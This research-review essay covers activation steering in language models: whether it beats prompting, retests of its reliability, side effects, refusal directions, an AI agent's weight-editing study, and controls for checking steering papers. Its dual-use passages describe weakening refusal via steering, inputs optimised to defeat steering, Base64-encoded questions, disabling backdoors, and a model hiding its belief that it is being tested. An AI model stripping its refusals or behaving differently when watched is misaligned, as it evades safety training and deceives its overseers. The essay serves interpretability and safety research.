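*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) revisits the objection that one neuron responds to several unrelated things by looking at what neurons add as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

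In the second part of the work, also from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used their output vectors to steer open-weight models. These vectors steered about as well as those from trained methods, and they required no labelled examples or trained dictionary. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labels. If the steering result holds up, a research group that can't afford to build another Gemma Scope will need one much less.

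### What steering is for

If a developer wants a chatbot to mention baseball, adding a sentence to the prompt is easier than steering and usually works better. The argument for steering depends on cases where prompting is not enough.

Steering may work better than prompting on behaviour that a model might conceal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates activations into English during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not mention this. An auditor can't fix the problem with a prompt, since telling a model to act as though nobody were testing it reveals the test. A vector that weakened the belief would add nothing to the text the model reads. However, the tool only reads activations,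 so the audit shows a need for such a vector but doesn't show that one would work.

A model may also resist an instruction because it conflicts with the model's training. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and compared the results with prompting at the same level of coherence. In Qwen 2.5, the all-layer imitation method scored 83.9 out of 100 for showing the trait, and prompting scored 71.6. In the two Llama models, the difference was a point or less. These results give only slight support to the idea that steering overcomes resistance, particularly because the method learned from cases where the prompt had succeeded.

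Steering is better suited than prompting to testing causes. An instruction to be honest changes activations at many layers and in many directions, so a researcher can't tell from an honest answer which change mattered. Adding one vector at one layer is a much narrower experiment. Prompting's higher score on AxBench is irrelevant here, because the researcher wants to know what a particular direction does rather than how to get the most of a concept into the output.

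But a direction that passes a test can still have a different effect at another strength or when combined with another direction. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered well for one task but produced an unrelated task when added together. A label such as "honesty vector" is therefore reliable only at the strengths somebody has tested.

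Finally, a developer may not be able to trust what is in the prompt. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the weakness with a model trained on both Wikipedia and Reddit. When it predicts the next word, it must infer from the text so far which kind of document it is in:

p(word) = p(word | Wikipedia) · p(Wikipedia | text) + p(word | Reddit) · p(Reddit | text)

Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.01 on Wikipedia and 0.20 on Reddit. If the text seems 90% likely to be from Wikipedia and 10% likely to be from Reddit, the insult's probability is 0.029. If somebody inserts a few sentences that reverse those odds, it rises to 0.181. Anyone who writes part of the text can therefore shift the model's behaviour, even if the developer wrote the instructions at the top.

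Hostile text can defeat a steering vector even though the vector isn't part of the text, because the text also changes the activations to which the developer adds the vector. Castillo and colleagues optimised inputs to counteract the steering, and defeated both prompting and activation steering on open models similar in size to their own 3-billion-parameter model. Their model held up better. It has a separate control channel that the text can't alter, and it learned to rely on that channel from the start of pre-training. The controls are 844 groups of sparse autoencoder features taken from Gemma 3. This protection requires training a new model, so developers can't add it to one that is already available for download.

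## What happened when steering results were tested again

AxBench and similar comparisons average a method's score over many prompts, so a vector's average can be fairly good even if it pushes some answers the wrong way. From July 2024, other groups retested contrastive activation addition and related methods, looking at individual inputs, free text, other models and side effects.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

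Tan and colleagues repeated contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 chat model. A model gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. For each question, the researchers took the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the answer that didn't. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of that line is the question's steerability. If the difference rises from −1 to 5 over that range, the slope is 6/3 = 2. A negative slope means the vector made the behaviour less likely.

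In every dataset, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half were negative. In some datasets, the slopes formed two distinct groups, one of them below zero. Random noise would not produce these groups, although it could make about half the slopes negative even if the vector did nothing.

The answer format caused part of the problem. Suppose steering raises the logit difference by 3 when B is the matching answer and lowers it by 1 when A is. The average effect is +1, even though half the questions moved the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind. One corrigibility dataset was easier to steer when the matching answer was B, and a self-awareness dataset when it was A. They had already balanced the letters in the training data, so balancing them doesn't solve the problem. In some datasets, answer letters and a similar bias between "Yes"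 and "No" explained much of the variation between questions, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

The vectors still worked fairly well when the prompts changed. The researchers added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, and the datasets that had been easiest to steer mostly stayed that way. The rank correlation was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the average effect was smaller. In a 2024 overview of this work, Braun and colleagues pointed out that a small test in a few contexts may therefore show whether a vector will work more generally. Transfer tended to be worse when the new prompt changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot. This is a practical problem because people usually want to steer a model toward something it doesn't already do.

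### Measures that mislead

Pres, Ruis and colleagues argued in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) that researchers should test steering on open-ended text and look at the model's probabilities as well as the words it produces. They also wanted scores that are comparable across behaviours, and a comparison with the unsteered model.

In one example, they steered Llama 2 toward corrigibility and asked whether it authorised a change to a more formal tone. The model authorised the change when given two lettered options, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". Rimsky and colleagues had reported the opposite result from the same model for what appears to be the same open question. Each result is a single answer that a small difference in set-up could change, so neither is strong evidence alone.

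Steering can also have an effect when the generated text suggests it failed. In another example, the researchers added a myopia vector and gave the model the start of an answer, "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The model chose the "latter option", which was to wait a year for a better car. But it had given "latter" and "immediate" the same probability, 0.39, so another random draw could easily have produced the short-sighted answer. Without steering, "immediate" was not among the model's ten most likely words.

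For a broader test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended prompts for each behaviour and had GPT-4 write answers that showed the behaviour and answers that showed its opposite. They then measured how much steering changed the likelihood of each answer. The table gives the results, in rescaled log-likelihoods, for the quarter of the answers on which the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest.

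| Vector | Rise for answers showing the target behaviour | Fall for opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (inference-time intervention) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Away from hallucination (contrastive activation addition) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Corrigibility (contrastive activation addition) | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Myopia (contrastive activation addition) | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The last two vectors made both kinds of answer less likely. They still widened the gap between the two kinds by 0.03, compared with 0.16 for inference-time intervention. Pres and colleagues concluded that earlier reports had overstated the effect of contrastive activation addition. A weakness of their measure is that Llama 2 might never have written GPT-4's sentences itself.

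### Predicting whether a vector will work

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 multiple-choice datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. The researchers found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering works on a dataset.

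Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets whose activation differences were more consistent, as measured by their cosine similarity with the average difference. Suppose a dataset has only two pairs of prompts, with differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences were instead (2, 6) and (2, −6), the average would still be (2, 0), but the similarity would be only 0.32. Both datasets yield the same steering vector, although it describes neither pair in the second dataset well.

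The other property is how well the steering direction separates the activations for matching and non-matching answers. Better separation also predicted larger effects and fewer reversals. Braun and colleagues rescaled the coordinates along that direction so that the two groups' averages were 1 and −1. If the values in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, fewer than 1% of the matching answers fall on the wrong side of zero, compared with about 31% if the standard deviation is 2.

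A researcher can calculate both properties before steering, which makes this one of the more useful results in the field. But it comes from only one model and from multiple-choice questions.

The wording of the training prompts mattered less. The researchers tried seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, and the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was as low as 0.07. But the vectors worked about equally well on average, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

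More training data does not fix an unreliable steering vector. With 5 to 30 training samples, the vector changed a lot depending on which samples the researchers drew. With 200 to 500, repeated draws gave nearly identical vectors, with similarities above 0.99. But the researchers had used 250 samples per dataset when they found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a third of the questions, so those vectors were unreliable even though they were stable.

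In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which extends this work, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to the method, arguing that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that a model represents in a more complicated way. That is plausible, but Tan and colleagues had suggested that a dataset may be of poor quality or may treat several distinct behaviours as one, and either problem would also make the differences inconsistent.

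### From one model to another

Tan and colleagues measured how steerable each of their datasets was in Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, and found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models. A behaviour that was easy to steer in one was usually easy to steer in the other. But they compared only two models, and a much larger study of related methods had less encouraging results.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods that earlier papers had tried on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, compares the next-word probabilities implied by the final layer with those implied by an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has grown, without adding a vector. The original study tested DoLa only on Meta's first LLaMA models and reported that it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 0.41 to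 0.64. After correcting a scoring error, Da Silva and colleagues got 0.52 instead of 0.64. With Llama 2 7B the score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44, with Llama 3 8B it stayed at 0.49, and with Qwen 2 72B it fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The researchers' suggested explanation is that right and wrong answers both started to gain probability at the same layer in the models they examined, so an earlier layer would offer little useful contrast.

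The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A researcher shows a model several pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and records activations that should capture the task. The researcher then inserts the recorded vector while the model processes a new country with no examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks and up to 36 models, which came from 14 families and had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many combinations of model and task exceeded a given share of the accuracy that five worked examples produced.

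| Method | Over 50% of that accuracy | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% | 16% |

Even the results in the second row are optimistic, because they are the best from a large search over settings. The function vector method is based on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task. In one version of Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had no effect until the researchers built it from 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512.

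Nobody knows why the models differ so much. Da Silva and colleagues compared features such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size and found no clear pattern. They also suspected the second stage of pre-training that many recent models go through, but when they tested saved versions of one model, OLMo, they saw no significant change between the stages. Their results show that success in one model family is weak evidence about another. The results don't count directly against refusal steering, because the methods tested are too different from it, and particularly since Arditi and colleagues found a working direction in all thirteen of their models.

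### Damage to other behaviour

Early steering papers usually checked for side effects with a knowledge test such as MMLU. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) checked for a much wider range. They used five methods to weaken refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then measured changes in everything else their benchmark covers. The full benchmark has 18 datasets.

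They summarised the side effects by squaring each change, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If the change is 0.3 on one of three datasets and zero on the other two, the result is √(0.09/3), or about 0.17, whereas a plain average would be 0.1. Squaring gives more weight to large changes and prevents changes in opposite directions from cancelling out.

By this measure, reasoning changed by less than 2 percentage points. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, and judgements about morality and politics, changed most, by over 10 points in Llama 3.1 and about 5 in the other two models. Weakening refusal tended to make models more sycophantic. Reducing one kind of hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A knowledge test would therefore miss most of the damage. The reasoning result may understate the loss, because the main tests were multiple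 choice and Raj later found a ten-point loss on school mathematics problems.

Siu and colleagues reduced the side effects by steering only when a prompt met a condition, as Lee and colleagues had done. This worked well for refusal but poorly for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions for the condition to separate them.

In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, testing each method with adjustable strength at several settings. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation method made the models express a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also doing more damage, on an equal-weight average of eleven measures. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the vector eliminated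 these gains or turned them into losses, so they probably reflect a real overlap between concepts.

They also applied vectors made from English examples to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller model, the difference-in-means vector raised the concept rating by 0.31 points out of 2, just as it had in English. But relevance to the user's request fell by 0.61 points, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26. A researcher who measured only the target concept would conclude that the vector worked as well in these languages as in English.

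Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most negative results, in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They fixed one steering strength for each method and model and set thresholds for control, general ability and robustness to altered prompts. They tested contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention on four models, using multiple-choice refusal questions. All eight combinations of method and model failed on control, and only one passed on robustness.

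Both results look worse than they are. Contrastive activation addition raised Llama 2 7B's average probability of the refusing answer from 0.65 to 0.77 but still failed the control threshold, which combined several requirements. Encoding the question in Base64, which turns readable text into a string of letters and digits, did the most damage. The probabilities then fell to around 0.5, as they would if the models were guessing, so the models may have been unable to read the question. The one combination that passed, on Gemma 7B, fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83% of its score, while Llama 2 7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51, keeping 66%. Gemma passed because its score was closer to 0.5 to begin with. When Ding and colleagues only put a role-playing instruction before the question, Llama 2's score rose slightly, to 0.80.

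### Directions with misleading names

A direction that detects a concept very well can still steer the model away from it, as the inverted attention heads that Torop and colleagues found show. In Qwen 2.5, one head's direction for wealth-seeking ranked a wealth-seeking text above a contrasting one 97% of the time, yet the more of it they added, the less often the model chose wealth-seeking answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest score when they added the direction was 0.5 below the highest score when they subtracted it. Tan and colleagues had seen reversals on particular questions, but this one held on average across questions, so changing the direction's sign corrects it.

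The researchers identified these inverted directions by steering one head and checking later heads that also detect the concept. Steering toward the concept along a normal direction strengthens the later heads' detection of it, while steering along an inverted direction weakens it. This check classified 82% of 90 directions correctly, but the researchers had picked the clearest cases, three inverted and three normal for each of five concepts in three models. The study therefore shows that inverted directions exist for all five concepts, including refusal, but not how common they are or why a model has them.

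Hewitt challenges the linear representation hypothesis more broadly with two examples. In one, a single vector steers toward a different task at each of four strengths. In the other, adding two vectors together produces an unrelated task.

Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with these odd properties, so they may be unlike anything the model normally uses. Hewitt replies that an average of activations is strange too, that trained vectors steer better than averages do, and that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these cases. The reply is fair, since people do steer with trained vectors, but finding counterexamples by searching for them doesn't show that vectors found in other ways behave like this. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, and argues only that researchers should not assume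 so without testing.

### Why refusal has held up better

Refusal directions have done better than most in these tests, mainly those computed from whole requests. Siu and colleagues found that steering changed refusal more than any other behaviour. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the two best methods achieved over half of the largest possible change in refusal, while no method reached 20% for bias. However, three of the five methods had little effect even on refusal. Vectors computed from answer letters have also done poorly. Rimsky and colleagues' refusal vector, for example, barely changed free text.

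The best-tested explanation is the geometry of the activations. Across 36 datasets, Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the activation differences were consistent and well separated, and Arditi and colleagues saw a very clean separation between harmful and harmless requests in Gemma 7B. But Braun and colleagues tested this on questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes, not on whole harmful requests. Nobody in these studies compared refusal with other behaviours in this way, so applying the result to refusal is an inference.

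Siu and colleagues suggest that refusal has a sharp boundary and that examples of it are plentiful, whereas hallucination isn't a single phenomenon. They call this a hypothesis and say their data can't distinguish it from the alternatives.

Refusal may also be easier to steer because the vector only has to trigger a response that safety training has already taught. Wang, Miehling and colleagues came closest to testing this. They found that refusals from safety training were much easier to control than refusals a user had asked for, but they measured the two kinds differently, which could also explain the result.

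Refusal is also easier to score well on, because a refusal needn't be useful. Siu and colleagues left out steering toward refusal because it makes models refuse everything. Joad and colleagues found that adding a refusal vector to every prompt also fails by the stricter standard of refusing the right requests.

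## The surge of cheap steering studies and how to check one

The original researchers could have caught many of these failures themselves, since a steering experiment costs very little to run. The low cost also means there are many steering results to check, and an AI agent can now produce one with almost no help.

### What a study costs

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits uses two bytes per parameter, or about 16 gigabytes in all, which fits on a single graphics card. Running it takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. To compute a vector from 256 prompts of 50 tokens each, a researcher needs about

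256 × 50 × 2 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁴ operations.

A data-centre card manages around 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so this takes a few seconds.

Testing the vector takes longer. Trying 20 layers and 8 strengths on 50 multiple-choice questions takes 8,000 runs. At 100 tokens per question, those runs need about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly two minutes. Written answers take longer because the model produces them one token at a time and a person or another model has to rate them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a sweep over 310 combinations of model and layer, with answers rated for only 113.

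Steering studies used to be limited mainly by the time researchers had to write prompts, debug code and decide what to try next. AI agents can now do much of this work.

### A steering study run by GPT-6 Astra

In early November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, described asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without gradient training. The small model is known to often repeat the same few lines until it reaches its token limit when it reasons before answering. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks.

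In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) used the published logs to explain what Astra did. Astra had a Python session and could run the model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of texts. It wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of the same reasoning. It recorded the residual stream on all eight texts and subtracted the productive average from the looping average, a method called difference-in-means. Scaling the result to length 1 gave a looping direction u.

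Astra then edited the MLPs in two layers. Each MLP adds a weighted sum of 3,584 fixed vectors to the residual stream. Astra picked the 64 vectors in each layer that contributed most to u on looping text, and replaced each one, w, with

w′ = w − 6u(u·w).

With a multiplier of 1, this would remove the part of w that lies along u, but a multiplier of 6 overshoots. If w has a coordinate of 2 along u, w′ has a coordinate of 2 − 12 = −10, so a vector that used to push the model towards looping now pushes it away from looping five times as hard.

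The logs include Astra's trials on practice problems, with a fresh batch for each edit.

| Edit to the two layers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| All vectors, multiplier 1 | 33 |
| All vectors, multiplier 3 | 48 |
| All vectors, random direction instead of u | 12.5 |
| 64 vectors per layer, multiplier 6 | 55 |

In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (posting as ZhiW, 2026) showed that this edit is a form of activation steering. Because the MLP's output is a sum, changing the vectors has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding a multiple of u to the residual stream at each token. The multiple depends linearly on the current activations, so the steering strength varies from token to token. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's real answers did.

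In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objected that a human engineer could have done the same work with the same tools. That is true, though Honnibal also accepted that models from a year or two earlier would have failed. Astra did most of what a steering paper requires. It confirmed the fault, wrote the contrasting examples, found a direction, tuned the strength and ran a random-direction control. People chose the problem, and their prompt mentioned looping as a possible cause. The work took about 10 hours, including 15 minutes to find the direction.

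The original report did not include a test of the unedited model with its reasoning switched off. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) ran that test, and the model scored 41.0%, so most of the apparent gain was available by changing a setting. In Syed's own run of the edited model, 52.1% of the answers were finished and correct. The edit therefore beat the setting by about 11 points instead of 40, and it used an average of 22,000 tokens per answer to do so. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the edited model scored only about 19%. The comparison is a little rough because the two tests used different methods to choose tokens, but steering studies often report gains that exceed the gain over an obvious alternative by this much.

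### AI-written papers at an interpretability workshop

An agent that can run the experiments can also write them up. Andy Arditi, who led the study of the refusal direction, was a programme chair of the 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop with Iván Arcuschin and Andrew Lee, and the three published an analysis of its submissions. The workshop received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The last two editions were seven months apart.

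The chairs ran every submission and every review through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. They split each paper into chunks and calculated the share that scored above 0.75. This measures the style of the writing, so it can't show whether a person or an agent designed the experiments. It would also flag a careful study if the author had a model write it up.

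AI-written text had become more common with each edition of the workshop, and the rejected papers had the most of it. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop rated most highly, had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Papers by people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both kinds of paper had more flagged text than average.

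The chairs rejected 59 papers before review for incomprehensible abstracts or egregiously fabricated references. The chairs are specialists in the subject, but they report that they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Reviewers complained about the time they had to spend on low-effort papers. The chairs asked for permission to publish heavily flagged abstracts as examples, but nearly all the authors declined.

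Reviewers were using language models too. Half of the 2026 reviews contained at least one flagged chunk, and 17% were flagged throughout. Heavily AI-written papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. The two kinds of review may have covered different papers, so the chairs also looked at 24 AI-written papers that had received both, and found that the AI-written reviews scored the same paper 1.38 points higher. The sample is small, but it suggests that peer review filters these papers less well when reviewers also rely on a model.

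The analysis covers interpretability as a whole. Nobody seems to have published a count of steering papers, so the claim that weak ones are multiplying is an inference from the field's growth and the few resources a steering study needs. Some of that growth is ordinary, since more people now study interpretability, and the chairs did not try to separate the causes.

The wider surge in papers began earlier. Singh (2025), writing for the research institute Data & Society, reported that the preprint server arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, and that its rejection rate had climbed sharply since 2023. The server's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh that most of the surge came from new submitters. Ginsparg's son had asked a chatbot how to publicise a theory of the universe, and in under five minutes it produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content. Moderators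 can no longer rely on good prose as a rough sign that somebody put effort into a paper.

### An invented weak study

A reader has to judge a steering paper by its controls. Suppose a student computes a sycophancy vector for an 8-billion-parameter chat model and tests it on 50 questions, each with two lettered answers. The model gives the sycophantic answer to 20 questions without the vector and to 28 with it, at the best layer and strength. The student reports that steering increases sycophancy by 16 percentage points.

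The 95% margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60/50 + 0.56 × 0.44/50) ≈ 0.19,

or 19 points. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 35.

This formula treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, but the student asked the same 50 questions twice. It would be more informative to count how many answers changed in each direction. If eight answers became sycophantic and none changed the other way, chance would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If 20 became sycophantic and 12 stopped being so, the total would also rise by eight, but chance would produce an imbalance that large about one time in five. The student gives only the totals, so a reader can't tell which happened.

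The choice of layer and strength is a bigger problem. The student tried 20 layers at 8 strengths each, for a total of 160 combinations. Even if the vector did nothing, about 0.05 × 160 = 8 of them would pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Neighbouring layers and strengths tend to give similar results, so the combinations that passed by chance would probably sit close together, and in a paper they could look like evidence that the middle layers control sycophancy.

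Luck can also account for the size of the effect. Suppose the vector had no effect and each of the 160 combinations produced 50 new answers, each with a 40% chance of being sycophantic. The best combination would then have about 29 sycophantic answers on average, slightly more than the student's 28.

### Fresh questions

To repair the study, the student first settles on one layer and strength, then tests them once on questions that weren't used to choose them. This rules out luck in the search as an explanation for the result. With 750 new questions, the margin of error falls to about 5 points. If sycophantic answers rise from 40% to 47% in this test, the effect is probably real, but less than half as large as originally claimed.

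New questions from the same dataset can share its quirks. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a steering vector to reduce sycophancy and tested it on independent data. They measured how far the model's preference shifted between a right and a wrong answer, and how often it chose the right one. The shift in preference carried over in only one of their models, Qwen3-14B, and the improvement in accuracy carried over in none of the cases they tested.

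### Random directions

Adding any large vector to a model's activations can change its answers, because it disturbs the model's computation. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

Harabor and colleagues used this control in their November 2026 study of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on. They tried to disable the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect models with backdoors, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. Without the random directions for comparison,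 any backdoor that the six-question direction happened to disrupt would have looked like a success.

If the student's vector beats 20 random directions, it ranks first of 21, which a meaningless vector would do about 5% of the time. To lower that to 1%, the student needs 99 random directions. Testing 99 directions on 750 questions takes about 20 minutes of computing, on the same assumptions as before.

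A control also has to be the same size as the intervention being tested, because random choices can fail at one size and work at another. Syed trained small sets of weights in the looping model to make it finish its answers. With 1,398 weights, the average score was 42.9% when the weights with the largest gradients were chosen and 16.3% when weights were chosen at random. With 139,750 weights, random choices did about as well as the selected ones. Syed concludes that an edit of that size, roughly the size of Astra's, isn't small for this behaviour.

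Luo and colleagues went furthest in working out what random directions can show. The usual practice is to match the vectors' lengths, but two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and not to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of every direction until it changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount. They also recorded their statistical tests and thresholds before seeing the results.

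Luo and colleagues then compared the sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B with three kinds of control. The first kind was a completely random direction. The second was a random mixture of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most. For the third, they took the pairs of examples used to compute the real vector, reversed the subtraction in randomly chosen pairs, and averaged again. This keeps the examples and the method the same but is meant to destroy the link with sycophancy.

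The real vector moved the model's preference by 4.23 logits. The table compares it with 320 directions of each kind.

| Kind of direction | Effect that 95% of them stayed below | Number that beat the real vector | Share with a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random mixture of main directions | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Same pairs, some reversed | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

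The vector beat the first two kinds on average effect but missed the 1% threshold against the third. The third is hard to beat because reversing pairs at random can produce an average on nearly the same line as the real vector. Suppose two pairs of prompts give differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), with an average of (3, 0). Reversing pairs at random gives (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability. Half of these directions, which are meant to be meaningless, lie on the same line as the real one. Using more pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the researchers rescale each average afterwards. All four directions that beat the real vector had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it, so they pointed in much the same direction.

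Completely random directions have the opposite weakness. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are almost perpendicular to the real vector, so outperforming them shows that the vector's direction matters but not that it represents sycophancy. A vector for disagreeing with the user about everything might pass the same test. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosine similarities beside the test result so readers can see what the comparison could rule out.

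The full test also required the vector to do well on the questions where steering worked worst, and the vector failed this part against all three kinds of direction. Luo and colleagues had not measured how often a good vector would pass, so they treat the failure as inconclusive. A vector for continuing English text in French did pass the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but those passes disappeared under slightly looser statistical assumptions.

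### A plain instruction

The student should also try prompting the model to agree with the user. If that raises sycophantic answers from 40% to 75%, the vector's 7-point effect has little practical use, and the paper can't claim that steering was needed. The prompt baseline doesn't matter much to a researcher who wants to know what a direction does, as the earlier comparison with Gemma 2 showed, but then the paper should make a claim about the direction, not about control.

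When a study compares a steering vector with an instruction, the instruction's wording deserves some of the effort that went into tuning the vector. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a particular marker more often when its prompt looks like a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero. Telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The prompts worked better than steering vectors overall, but a researcher who had tried only the deployment wording might have concluded that prompting barely works.

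The best baseline is whatever a sensible user would try first. That may be a plain instruction, but for Astra's edit it was switching off the reasoning.

### Letters and written answers

The student's vector may encode something about answer letters. The easiest test is to keep the vector and change which letter goes with which answer.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether steering vectors follow an answer's meaning or its letter. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built vectors to move the model from one label towards another while A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. With those letters, the vectors moved the model towards the intended label by an average of 4.63 on the paper's scale. They then made A mean expected, B taboo and C normal. The same vectors still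 moved the model towards the old letters, by 3.00, while their effect on the intended meanings was −0.33. A vector meant to favour "expected" therefore mostly favoured C, even when C meant "normal".

When Gao and colleagues replaced the letters with X, Y and Z, the effect moved to the letter in the same place in the sequence, so C became Z. Changing the order of the options made less difference. Vectors built from another dataset of moral judgements followed the meaning more than the letter, but a good score under one set of letters doesn't show which of the two a vector follows.

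Written answers are a stronger test because the model doesn't choose a letter. Gao and colleagues also applied the public vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to the two smaller Llama 2 chat models, collected 918 written answers, and found that these can lead to different conclusions from multiple-choice scores. Suppose that in the invented study, sycophancy in written answers goes from 22% to 24%, which is within the margin of error. The student has then found a vector that affects which letter a model picks but has no clear effect on what it writes.

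### Damage to other abilities

Steering can also make a model's answers more sycophantic by making it worse at everything, including working out which answer is true. Testing the steered model on unrelated tasks can rule this out for the abilities tested. The tests should include written answers, because Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's writing.

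Such tests need enough questions to detect the damage. Syed's largest edit lowered the small model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 34.1% to 29.3% with reasoning switched off. Syed notes that the edit may slightly hurt programming but that the drop isn't statistically significant. Reporting only "no significant loss" would be accurate but would mislead readers.

### Another model family

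The results so far might hold for only one model, so the student should repeat the final test on a model from another developer, not just on another size from the same family. This rules out a quirk of one company's training, and it often changes the result. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Gao and colleagues' vectors followed letters more than meaning on average across four models, but in Qwen 2.5 they followed meaning more.

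Astra also tried to improve the second model, Gemma 3 270M, at mathematics and failed. That model rarely loops, so the same kind of edit had little to fix. The failure limits the claim that Astra can improve models by editing weights, but it is weak evidence about whether a looping direction exists in other models that loop.

### A checked judge

Researchers usually have a language model rate written answers because human rating is slow. Its errors can favour the hypothesis. It may detect which answers are supposed to score well, give higher ratings to whichever answer comes first, or share tendencies with the model it is rating.

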